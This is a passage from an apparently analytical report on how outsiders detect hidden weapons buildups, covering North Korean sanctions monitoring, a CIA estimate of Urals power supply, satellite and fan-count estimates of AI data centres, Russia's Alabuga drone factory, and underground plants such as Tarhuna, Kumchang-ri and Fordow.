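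Meanwhile, North Korea launched about 150 ballistic missiles between 2019 and April 2025, tested solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles and expanded its enrichment plants. It also kept buying foreign parts. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines captured weapons, studied a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Ukraine in January 2024. The organisation linked 75 per cent of the components to US companies and 16 per cent to European ones, according to Security Council Report's *March 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

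The arsenal might have grown faster without the monitors. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reported that a human rights group in Seoul and the British researchers Data Desk found that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded without UN oversight. But the Panel described a "massive increase" in illegal coal and oil transfers in 2018, while it was still operating, so its closure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. New sanctions have also followed the MSMT's findings. In October 2026 its members and the European Union welcomed recent American, Australian and EU measures, and North Korea replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

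### Watching a company instead of a country

A team set up to look for private buildups would lack much of what made the Panel's work possible. The Panel always knew whom it was investigating. Analysts could cover half of the known illegal transfers by watching six tankers, or watch the port of Nampo to see where the fuel arrived. A team looking for a secret drone plant would not know which lorries served it, and lorries, unlike ships, do not publicly broadcast their positions.

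The law also made the Panel's evidence easier to interpret. Because the Security Council had banned ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels, a clear photograph of such a transfer was evidence of a violation, whatever the fuel was for. A company breaks no rule by buying motors and batteries, so a monitor would have to show what the company intended to do with them. The Panel also received intelligence because several governments regarded North Korea as a threat and had been watching it for decades, but those governments would have no such intelligence on a robotics firm founded three years ago.

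A government investigating a company on its own territory could order it to answer questions, a large advantage over the Panel, journalists and researchers. The former coordinator warned that a monitor outside the UN would need expensive legal help, because sanctions evaders would try to tie it up in court. A manufacturer with a real crop-spraying business would probably have better lawyers and a stronger case than a shell company in Belize.

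## Electricity, heat, freight and construction as evidence of a hidden plant

A plant has to draw electricity, get rid of heat and take deliveries, even if its owner's lawyers can delay an investigator's questions for months. How much these traces reveal depends mostly on what the plant makes. Some industrial processes use as much electricity as a city, while drone assembly mostly involves fastening bought components together and looks from outside like much other light industry.

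### The Urals power grid

Early uranium enrichment used more electricity than almost anything else a government has tried to hide. Gaseous diffusion, the main method of the 1950s, pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 passes through them slightly more easily. The pumps run day and night, so a plant's electricity supply is a good guide to how much uranium it can enrich.

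In 1958 the CIA wanted to know how much power reached three closed sites in the Urals. It knew that Kyshtym made plutonium and that Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium by diffusion, but not what a complex near Nizhnyaya Tura was for. The Soviet Union treated the region's electricity supply as secret and severely restricted travel there. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a declassified CIA article by Lowenhaupt, describes how Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves worked out the supply from a photograph in a Soviet magazine.

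The photograph showed the control room of the Urals grid, with a large wall diagram of its power stations, lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edges were missing. Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity from a similar room, doubted anyone could read it. Then he recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm, because he had seen the same arrangement of power lines in a Soviet trade journal. From there he could follow other lines whose construction the Soviet press had reported. British engineers had visited two of the stations in 1957 and found five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the symbols on the diagram.

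Filling in the rest took about five months and roughly 140 other sources. Most were Soviet newspapers and technical journals, but they also included returned prisoners of war and photographs taken from balloons. A book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from there and got only as far as Verkh Neyvinsk, which meant the line ran to the enrichment plant there.

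In April 1959 Reeves estimated the plant's electricity supply at 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 per cent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site three months later, and the pictures showed that his estimate was about 10 per cent too high. Cloud covered Kyshtym, so the flight provided no check on his estimate of 150 megawatts for the plutonium site there.

The measurement was remarkable, but the CIA already knew where the plants were, and the electricity supply did not show what the Nizhnyaya Tura complex was for. Reeves estimated that the complex used up to 100 megawatts. It turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. Work on all three sites had begun in 1946–47, in dense forest, and their towns did not appear on maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. Lowenhaupt had wanted aerial photographs much earlier. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a proposal to fly a bomber from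 Iran across the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The US secretary of state rejected the proposal in December 1949.

Verkh Neyvinsk was also easier to measure because it was so large. A later CIA report put generating capacity in the Urals area at about 6,500 megawatts, so the plant's supply equalled roughly 15 per cent of the total. By comparison, a drone assembly hall of 10,000 square metres would use only one megawatt if its lights, tools and ventilation drew 100 watts per square metre, which is a guess and probably a generous one. The agency's economists were trying to find the atomic plants' consumption by subtracting ordinary demand from total generation. With that method, an error equal to 1 per cent of the region's capacity, or 65 megawatts, would be enough to hide 65 such halls.

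Some weapons plants have also become harder to find from their electricity use. Iraq's plant at Tarmiya still needed its own large substation, but centrifuges use only a few per cent as much electricity as gaseous diffusion for the same output. A government could get far more accurate figures from a domestic company's electricity bills than Reeves had, but a plant drawing one megawatt could just as easily be a plastics factory or a large bakery.

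### Heat and traffic

Nearly all the electricity a factory uses ends up as heat, which thermal sensors on aircraft or satellites can measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) suggests using these sensors to study data centres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres. Heat from roofs, cooling equipment and substations would probably be visible at that resolution, according to the paper, which did not test this.

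Heat is easier to see when it is concentrated. A planned data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would have a capacity of 100 megawatts on 100,000 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunlight delivers to the ground. The hypothetical drone hall would produce a tenth as much. In winter, its heating might distinguish it from an empty warehouse, though an occupied furniture factory would be warm too. Melted snow on the roof can reveal the heating even in an ordinary photograph, as it did at Kangson and at Russia's drone factory at Alabuga.

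Traffic is also better evidence of how busy a site is than of what it makes. Harner, Groener and Pritt (2020), in *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery*, used free radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellite, which covered the same ground every 12 days. Because the resolution is low, their method judges from the image's texture how many vehicles and how much equipment are there. It works at a location the analyst has already chosen.

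Sharper photographs show individual lorries, but only at one moment. If one delivery lorry stands outside for an hour of each ten-hour working day, a photograph taken at a random time in that day has a 10 per cent chance of showing it. An analyst who gets one such photograph a month would wait ten months on average to see a lorry. Even then, the analyst might mistake a plant for a warehouse, since the Federation of American Scientists advises that a large building with only lorries or loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

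### Counting fans at data centres

Data centres are the best current test of what outsiders can measure, partly because their owners sometimes disclose the true figures. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, announced a public database of 13 American sites. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

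The method, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, depends on the fact that the chips' heat has to go somewhere. At most large sites the cooling equipment stands outside the buildings or on the roof. Analysts identify what type it is, count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Then

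IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI normally calculates the whole site's peak demand by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At one building in Google's Omaha data centre, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, a model gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

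The model was also close in the only other case where Epoch AI had obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases, Epoch AI has compared the model's estimates with less direct evidence, such as the number of chips a company says it has installed, and they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of those reference values. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same cases. More cautiously, 80 per cent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is usually between about 70 and 140.

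Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Some of the rest may be missing only because the group started with the United States and gives priority to the largest sites. But although hardly any of these companies are trying to conceal that they have data centres, the public map probably covers only about half of the total after a year of work. *How to Catch a GPU* got further by tracing chips to their owners, but this does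 not show which building a chip is in.

Epoch AI finds most data centres through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked for cleared land in satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centres by chance, including Microsoft and Amazon sites in Ohio that they noticed while looking for one of Meta's.

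### Construction at Ajman and gas turbines in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' study focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. According to the study, identifying the main features of these large data centres requires images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, and identifying the small fans on some cooling units requires a resolution better than 30 centimetres.

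In Ajman, the study compared satellite images with announcements by the builder, Khazna. Khazna said in mid-October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free image from the day before shows disturbed soil inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows parts of the foundations still missing, and pictures from that summer show the steel going up. The April announcement was probably several months early.

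The images of Ajman taken before the announcement are more relevant to a secret plant. In May 2024 the site had two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. An analyst who found it could have learned little from the picture except that someone was about to build something.

One of the study's cases was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third was about the same size as the larger one, so the study's estimate for it was also about 150 megawatts, which the utility's figures supported. The estimate for the whole site, based on its cooling equipment, was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

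Aerial photographs of the same site led to enforcement. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12. Anyone with the photograph and the permit could compare the number of turbines on site with the number allowed.

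In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellite images would help much in tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that the number and type of chips and the power they use are hard to determine from pictures. Fan counts partly solve this problem by providing useful estimates of power at many large sites, but they don't show which chips are installed. Unless a company discloses this, Epoch AI infers the type from records of the company's purchases.

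The sceptics still have the better case on undeclared sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), including Heim, count satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to methods such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews in their working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Even the Federation of American Scientists, whose study is more optimistic, says the images are not well suited to finding data centres whose location is unknown, because the buildings may look too generic.

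### Searching a region for new buildings

A computer can compare images of far more land than human analysts can. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a programme called SMART to produce automatic worldwide alerts about changes of interest, and chose heavy construction as the first test. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, by Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, describes the software, which has to find building sites of more than 8,000 square metres, a little larger than a football pitch, and work out when construction began and ended. The table describes the programme's satellites and shows how many pixels a site of that size would fill.

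| Satellites | Resolution (metres) | Time between images | Pixels covering an 8,000 m² site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 in colour | 15 days | About 9 |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 in colour | 5–10 days | 80 |
| Planet | 3–5 | 1 day | About 320–890 |
| WorldView | 0.3–0.5 in black and white | 1–6 months | About 32,000–89,000 |

*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-stage search system of Kitware, a software company that took part in the programme. The system first searches a whole region at a resolution of 10 metres, using one averaged image per satellite per year to suppress clouds and seasonal changes. A neural network, a program trained on labelled examples, scores each pixel for signs of construction. The system outlines the high-scoring areas and discards any smaller than 7,200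 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres. It then examines the rest at a resolution of 2 metres and rejects those that do not look like sites being cleared or built on.

*WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the first stage on free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images from 17 regions. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of real sites it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged 43 per cent and ranged from 0 to 71 per cent. If the two shares were equal, an F1 score of 43 per cent would mean that the model found 43 of every 100 real sites and that 57 of every 100 alarms were false. False alarms covered an average of 2.5 per cent of the land without construction, and 11.5 per cent in the region with the best F1 score.

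Sharper images and newer models would presumably do better, and Crall and colleagues report that their system's scores rose over 18 months of further training. But the published test was easier than giving a warning in real time. The model could assess each moment using images from up to three years before and after it, while an analyst trying to stop an 18-month buildup would have only the earlier images.

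Even a mediocre automated search can save money on satellite images. High-resolution images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so covering a country of 300,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $4.5 million. If the software wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of the country, buying images of only the flagged areas, including the much smaller area of real sites, would cost little more than $110,000. The saving is worth less if the software misses the secret plant.

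Even if SMART detected every construction project, many would be harmless, and the results would not show which ones were weapons plants. One of its regions, about 400 square kilometres around Dubai, had more than 250 construction projects between 2014 and 2021. The programme puts factories, warehouses, power plants and ports in a single industrial category.

Software that identifies a building's purpose is still at an early stage. In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) turned SMART's labels into 65,511 questions and answers about single images, and about 2.3 million more that compare two images of the same site. They hope to train a model to identify a finished building as a probable data centre, but have not yet published any results. Targets with a distinctive layout are easier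 for software to identify. Anti-aircraft missile sites often have one, but a drone assembly hall doesn't particularly need one.

A cue can shorten the list of buildings to check, which better images cannot do. Epoch AI's analysts had to search only one county in Mississippi, and they knew whose buildings to look for. A search for new construction would miss the disused washing-machine plant, because the company leased the building and made its changes indoors, so analysts would need some other lead.

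## Russia's Alabuga drone factory as seen from outside

Russia's main attack-drone factory also began in buildings left over from another project. It stands in the Alabuga special economic zone, an industrial park near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometres from Ukraine. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia needed far more drones than it could make. Iran supplied the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies to a preset target and explodes, and agreed to help Russia make its own version, the Geran-2.

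Much of the public record comes from commercial satellite images. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces construction from 2021 to February 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank headed by the former weapons inspector David Albright, has tracked the site since 2022. The Washington Post also obtained internal documents from someone involved in the work.

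| Date | At the site | What outsiders knew or published |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 to April 2022 | Builders put up two halls of 38,000 square metres each for another project | Nothing about drones |
| August 2022 | Conversion begins, with paving work and large lorries delivering equipment | Nothing public about a drone factory |
| November 2022 | Engineers plan the production line | The Post reports a deal between Russia and Iran to make drones in Russia |
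| January to February 2023 | An Iranian delegation visits, and crates of Iranian drones arrive | The Wall Street Journal names the town, but the Institute cannot find the factory |
| June to July 2023 | Netting appears over the roofs | The White House identifies the two halls on 9 June |
| August to September 2023 | A walkway joins the halls, builders finish a security wall, and regular production apparently starts | The Post publishes details of the leaked documents in August |
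| September 2024 | Two more halls are complete | The Institute estimates that Alabuga is reaching its 6,000-drone goal a year early |
| July 2025 | More than 100 dormitories are finished or under construction | Russian state television shows the production line |
| February 2026 | The complex has up to 116 buildings | CSIS publishes its study in March |

### Ten months to a public identification

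Renewed work became visible from above in August 2022. The press named the town about six months after that date, and the White House identified the buildings about ten months after it. The satellite image the White House released was taken in April 2023, according to AP's *U.S. says Iran is helping Russia build an attack drone factory* (2023), so American officials may have known about the halls for some time. Work may also have resumed before it became visible in August.

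Researchers without access to intelligence had less success. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2023 that an Iranian delegation had visited an "empty site" in Yelabuga where a factory would be built. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga?*, tried to find it. Alabuga had about 82 industrial and other facilities, and none of the listed companies seemed to have a mainly military purpose or much visible security. But the satellite image in their report dated from April 2022, four months before work began to convert two halls into the factory. The description "empty site" was also unhelpful, because those halls already looked nearly finished from outside.

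A newspaper had narrowed the search from Russia to one town, but experienced analysts still could not identify the right building or company. Their best lead was Albatross, a company that sold surveillance drones for mapping farmland. It had just announced a plant in the zone and expected a quarter of its orders to come from the military. The lead was reasonable, and the complex reportedly went on to make Albatross drones, but leaked documents later showed that another company, JSC Alabuga, was mainly responsible for the Shahed.

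Ten months is fast compared with the six years it took to identify Syria's reactor. In both cases, a foreign partner's involvement gave observers a lead. Western officials already knew that Iran was shipping drones to Russia, and the early reports about the factory were about Iran's role in it.

### What the leaked documents added

The person who gave the documents to the Washington Post opposed the war and hoped publicity would bring sanctions. The files included blueprints, personnel records and presentations to the Defence Ministry. They set out a three-stage plan to deliver 6,000 drones by September 2025. Workers would first reassemble drones from Iran, then build airframes for Iranian engines and electronics, and finally make more than 4,000 drones with little Iranian help.

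The engineers used code words, calling the drones "boats" and the explosives "bumpers". Only four of the 130 electronic components came from Russia. None of the 130 appeared to be made exclusively for military drones, so the parts list alone would not have revealed that the plant was making them.

The Institute's researchers thought the documents looked authentic, and later images supported this. An image from September 2023 showed the motor test cells, outer wall and checkpoints that appeared in the plans, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Construction of Russian factory for Iranian-designed drones progressing* (2023).

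The source also described disorder inside the factory that satellites could not have shown. When an early shipment arrived, the staff had no forklift to load the crates. They unpacked the drones in a nearly empty warehouse and tried to assemble them on the floor. Managers then bought tables and spent a week photographing a fake assembly line to impress the Defence Ministry. An analyst counting lorries would probably have overestimated the factory's progress, and the ministry may have too.

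The leak came despite strict precautions. A retired officer of the Federal Security Service ran security, and managers had taken the passports of highly skilled employees. The plan called for 810 workers on each of three daily shifts, or 2,430 in all. For a group of that size, Grimes's two leak rates imply a yearly chance of exposure of about 1 per cent (the PRISM rate) or 45 per cent (the FBI rate). A Russian news outlet was reporting on some of the documents by July 2023, less than a year after the conversion began. That fits the higher rate better, whereas Iraq's experience fitted the lower one. One leak is too little evidence to choose between the rates, especially since the factory was short of staff and some of its workers disliked what they were making.

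Even with the documents, the Institute's researchers underestimated the pace of production. In August 2023 they thought Alabuga was unlikely to deliver the 6,000 drones on time. Thirteen months later, *Imagery Update* (Albright and Faragasso, 2024) predicted that the factory would reach the total a year early, based on the number of Shaheds Russia had launched at Ukraine.

### Walls, walkways and roofs

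Once analysts knew which two halls to watch, they could identify the factory's other buildings, largely from how Russia protected and connected them. Bermudez and colleagues treat the security wall as the factory's boundary. In February 2025 Russia extended the wall around two newer halls to the west, and Bermudez and colleagues call this a clear sign that both are involved in drone production. But a wall would suit either of the possible uses that the Institute had more cautiously suggested for the halls in September 2024, manufacturing or storing components.

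The first covered walkway let people and light equipment move unseen between the original halls. Later walkways extended this cover to other halls, warehouses and dormitories. Anyone with a satellite image can still see which buildings the walkways connect.

Netting helps analysts in a similar way, because Russia presumably puts it over the buildings it most wants to protect from Ukrainian drones. What looked like netting began to appear over two older buildings in November 2025, and the CSIS study concluded that they had more likely than not become significantly involved in drone production.

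The clearest sign of weapons was a concrete structure, 36 by 23 metres, that builders had covered with earth by September 2025. The design is standard for storing explosives, and the structure may hold warheads. A second one seemed to be under construction in February 2026.

Snow helped show which buildings were in use. Albright, Burkhard and Cheng (2023), in *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, examined an image from late November 2023 in which the two drone halls had only a thin layer of snow on their roofs, while every other visible building was well covered. The halls were too large to clear by hand, so heat from inside had probably melted the snow. The researchers also used the leaked floor plans to find the roof above the motor test cells. It was white with snow, so the cells may have been idle that day. Without the plans and the White House's disclosure,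 the researchers could have learned only that two large buildings were warm.

These clues gave little early warning. The CSIS study dates none of them to before June 2023, when the White House identified the plant, and the explosives store appeared about three years after the conversion began. Before June 2023, an analyst would have seen two large halls with new driveways and delivery lorries, like those at many other factories.

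Observers also disagree about some dates. The CSIS study puts the first netting in the summer of 2023, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* reports that workers began installing it after the first Ukrainian strike, in April 2024. The study also dates the start of work on the two western halls to about March 2024, although the Institute had already seen rows of pillars there in November 2023. Errors of a few months would matter a great deal to a government with only eighteen months to stop a buildup.

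### What the images could not show

By February 2026 the two original halls had become a complex of up to 116 buildings on 2.82 square kilometres, with 67 finished housing blocks that could hold about 20,000 workers. The production halls and warehouses for which Bermudez and colleagues give sizes total about 323,000 square metres, more than four times the area of the original halls. They do not give a size for every building, but the total is small enough that most of the site must be open ground.

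They also repeat a report that the factory makes more than 5,500 drones a month, but say that imagery alone cannot confirm the production rate or which models it makes. Six months later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* described the figure as an estimate by CSIS, so a reader could easily have assumed that someone had calculated it from satellite images.

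A claim by the factory's director, Timur Shagivaleev, also changed as others repeated it. *Russia lifts lid on secretive drone factory* (Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues, 2025) quotes him saying on Russian television in July 2025 that the plant was making nine times more drones than originally planned. He did not say over what period. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) gives the figure as nine times the output of 2024.

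Floor area is a poor substitute for production figures, partly because a finished hall may stand empty for months. An analyst who estimated drone output directly from new roofs would have counted some drones long before they were made. According to the CSIS study's dates, one hall was finished on the outside in April 2023 and operating a year later, while another took ten months.

In 2024 Albright and Faragasso concluded from leaked documents and other information that one building at Alabuga was making drone engines, and more than 200 cars outside suggested that it was busy. The two thought the metal parts came from elsewhere because they could see no sign of a foundry's heat or fumes. The television programme then showed engine production at Alabuga, which surprised several experts, and Albright said the site might have furnaces or a small foundry after all.

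Investigators learned mostly from wreckage which drones Russia was making and how much it relied on Iran. In November 2022, a Ukrainian think tank examined a downed Geran-2 and found an Iranian motor and warhead. Conflict Armament Research examined two that fell in July 2023 and concluded from the components that Russia had begun making its own version. *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) reported that, according to documents leaked in 2024, Alabuga was ordering thousands of warheads from other Russian companies. The researchers could not confirm that the documents were genuine, but found them consistent with earlier leaks and battlefield reports.

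Analysts could count the dormitories but could not see who lived in them or what those people did. The number of beds is also uncertain. The CSIS figures imply about 300 people per building, while the Institute estimated in 2025 that the dormitories then under construction could hold up to 40,000 people, or about 385 for each of the 104 buildings visible that July.

Information about the workers came from recruitment records and people on the site. Faragasso and Albright's *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (2024) found that Alabuga recruited people mainly aged 16 to 22, including students and foreigners. According to 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025), one programme offered young women from poorer countries a choice of careers, but almost all of them seem to have ended up making drones.

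Ukrainian military intelligence said in November 2025 that Russia planned to bring about 12,000 North Koreans to the Alabuga zone. By September 2026, sanctions monitors thought as many as 25,000 might be making drones at Alabuga and elsewhere in Russia, according to Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026). *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that a court in Yelabuga convicted a North Korean man of stealing and using a credit card, and that the case incidentally revealed he worked at the plant.

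### Growth after exposure

The White House identified the factory about fifteen months before it reached its 6,000-drone goal. That was ample warning, but no one was able to stop it. When Albright and Burkhard published *Visible Progress at Russia's Shahed Drone Production Site* in November 2023, they still could not find JSC Alabuga on any public American or allied sanctions list. Heavy sanctions followed, but the plant kept expanding. Ukrainska Pravda counted only three Ukrainian drone strikes by May 2026, two of which missed their intended targets.

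The site has grown since the CSIS study. Kyiv Post reported that the zone as a whole gained 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, and that work had begun on another 450 hectares to the south. The study's figure of 2.82 square kilometres covers only the buildings linked to drones, so these figures cannot be added to it. Russia has also started moving some production underground.

Air defences around Alabuga have also grown, from 23 positions that Ukrainska Pravda verified in May to 33 in a satellite image from 21 October, according to The Insider's *Number of air defense positions around Russia's Alabuga drone production hub rises* (2026). Cha and Kim's *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga* (2026) counts more than 8,000 drones that Russia launched at Ukraine in May 2026.

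By then Russia was hardly trying to hide the factory's existence. Analysts found 745 paid advertisements and reviews for its training college on 550 Russian YouTube channels, with 338 million views in total. In one, a student says he works at the world's largest drone factory. But Shagivaleev has called the plant the "most secretive" of its kind, and that may be true of its production figures.

The ten-month delay is therefore weak evidence of how long a carefully hidden plant would stay secret. Russia was openly at war and could rely on distance and air defences when secrecy failed. A company hiding from its own government would lack that protection, but it would also not need roof netting or air-defence missiles around its car park, which protect a site the enemy has already located. If robots did most of the work, it would not need to advertise for thousands of workers either.

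## Underground weapons plants and how they are found

Rock hides an underground weapons plant's halls, machines and staff from cameras overhead. It also hides much of the plant's heat, and there is no roof where melting snow could reveal it. But digging the tunnel leaves heaps of broken rock, entrances, roads for lorries and often a store for explosives. Once the plant is running, it still needs power, ventilation, workers and deliveries from the surface.

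The heaps of excavated rock give a rough idea of how much space has been dug out. An AP report carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, describes new tunnel entrances near Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that are 6 metres wide and 8 metres high. If broken rock takes up 50% more space than solid rock, a heap of 72,000 cubic metres came from 48,000 cubic metres of mountain. That is enough for a kilometre of tunnel of this size or a single hall 10 metres high, 20 metres wide and 240 metres long, and the heap would look the same in either case.

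Analysts may therefore find an underground site without learning its layout, its contents or whether it is operating. They know the layout of the main halls at Natanz only because Iran built them in an open pit, where they could be photographed, and covered them afterwards. No such construction photographs exist for a plant tunnelled into a mountain. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, laid an old construction photograph of Natanz over a picture of the bomb damage and concluded that two American bombs had probably gone straight into an enrichment hall. They could also tell that the plant was idle, because Iran had scattered at least 19 of its cooling units around the site.

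### Libya's two chemical plants

Libya built its first chemical weapons plant above ground at Rabta, south of Tripoli, and said it made medicines. Companies from a dozen countries helped, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, and the Reagan administration publicly identified the plant in the autumn of 1988. Arms Control Wonk's *Tarhuna CW Facility* (2007) recounts that American intelligence knew the wall thickness and the sewer layout. Washington still struggled to convince its European allies. Libya closed the plant in 1990, blaming a fire, after making about 23 tonnes of mustard gas.

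Libya then began tunnelling at Tarhuna, about 60 kilometres from the capital. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* describes two concrete-lined tunnels, 60 to 140 metres long, under 30 metres of sandstone. The United States noticed the work almost at once. Wisconsin Project's *Libya Chemical Milestones* dates the first American intelligence on the site to 1991, while the State Department later thought work had begun in about 1992. In February 1996 the director of the CIA, John Deutch, accused Libya of building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant there. Pike's *Tarhunah chemical weapons facility* (1996) reports that Libya said the site was for training workers on a water project, and that its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, called the American photographs fakes. By the end of 1997 the State Department was reporting that construction had stopped.

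When Libya gave up its chemical weapons, it declared one production plant, at Rabta, and two storage sites, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. It did not declare Tarhuna. Jeffrey Lewis, writing on Arms Control Wonk, wondered whether Tarhuna had been a false positive. It might also have been a real project that American pressure stopped before there was a plant to declare. Libya owned a second set of production equipment, still in crates, but this may have been a spare line for Rabta. The declaration was also incomplete, since the government that replaced Gaddafi in 2011 found undeclared mustard shells.

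The public evidence about Rabta included details of the building that foreign contractors would have known. For Tarhuna, a general showed Congress an illustration and personally vouched for the intelligence.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The United States began to suspect Kumchang-ri, in north-western North Korea, after satellites photographed tunnels and pipelines there in 1989, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working at the site. The heaps of soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, and the dams and pipeline could have been its cooling system. South Korean reports collected in FAS's *Kumchangni* put the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, which could hold a 200-megawatt reactor. The same volume could also be 8 kilometres of tunnel as wide and high as the entrances at Natanz.

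At the time, Kenneth Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that intelligence officials were leaking the story to influence policy, that North Korea put many kinds of facility underground, and that the United States should inspect the site before deciding what it was.

North Korea first asked for $300 million to let the Americans in, then settled for aid. NTI values the food North Korea received after the visit at about $300 million. But the Arms Control Association reports that Washington insisted the food was purely humanitarian and that the agreed reward was a potato-growing project.

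Fourteen Americans visited an underground site in North Korea in May 1999. They spent two days measuring and filming every underground area, according to the State Department account reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. They concluded that the layout did not suit a reactor like Yongbyon's or a plant for extracting plutonium, though North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes. A second team found the tunnels just as empty a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

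The empty tunnels proved little about what North Korea had intended. *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that nobody would expect to see such equipment at that stage of construction. The measurements were better evidence, but only people inside could take them, and they came ten years after the first photographs. NTI also reports a defector's claim that the tunnels vented fumes from a uranium mill about 30 kilometres away, which would have required an implausibly long duct.

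The original clues were accurate, but they supported one another less than they seemed to. If North Korea had only a few crews able to dig on that scale, the same crew would turn up at any large tunnel, and an army that digs a lot will leave many heaps of soil.

### Fordow, found before it opened

In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before becoming confident of its purpose. Inspectors who visited that October found no centrifuges installed, and enrichment began only in December 2011.

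The tunnel failed to keep Fordow secret until it was ready, but it made the plant very hard to destroy, and Fordow lasted almost sixteen years after its exposure. According to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, the plant was at least 80 metres down, while the largest American conventional bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped 12 of these bombs on the plant's ventilation shafts, which could carry the blast into the centrifuge hall. The planners needed to know where the shafts were and where they led, and CSIS suspects they had drawings of the plant.

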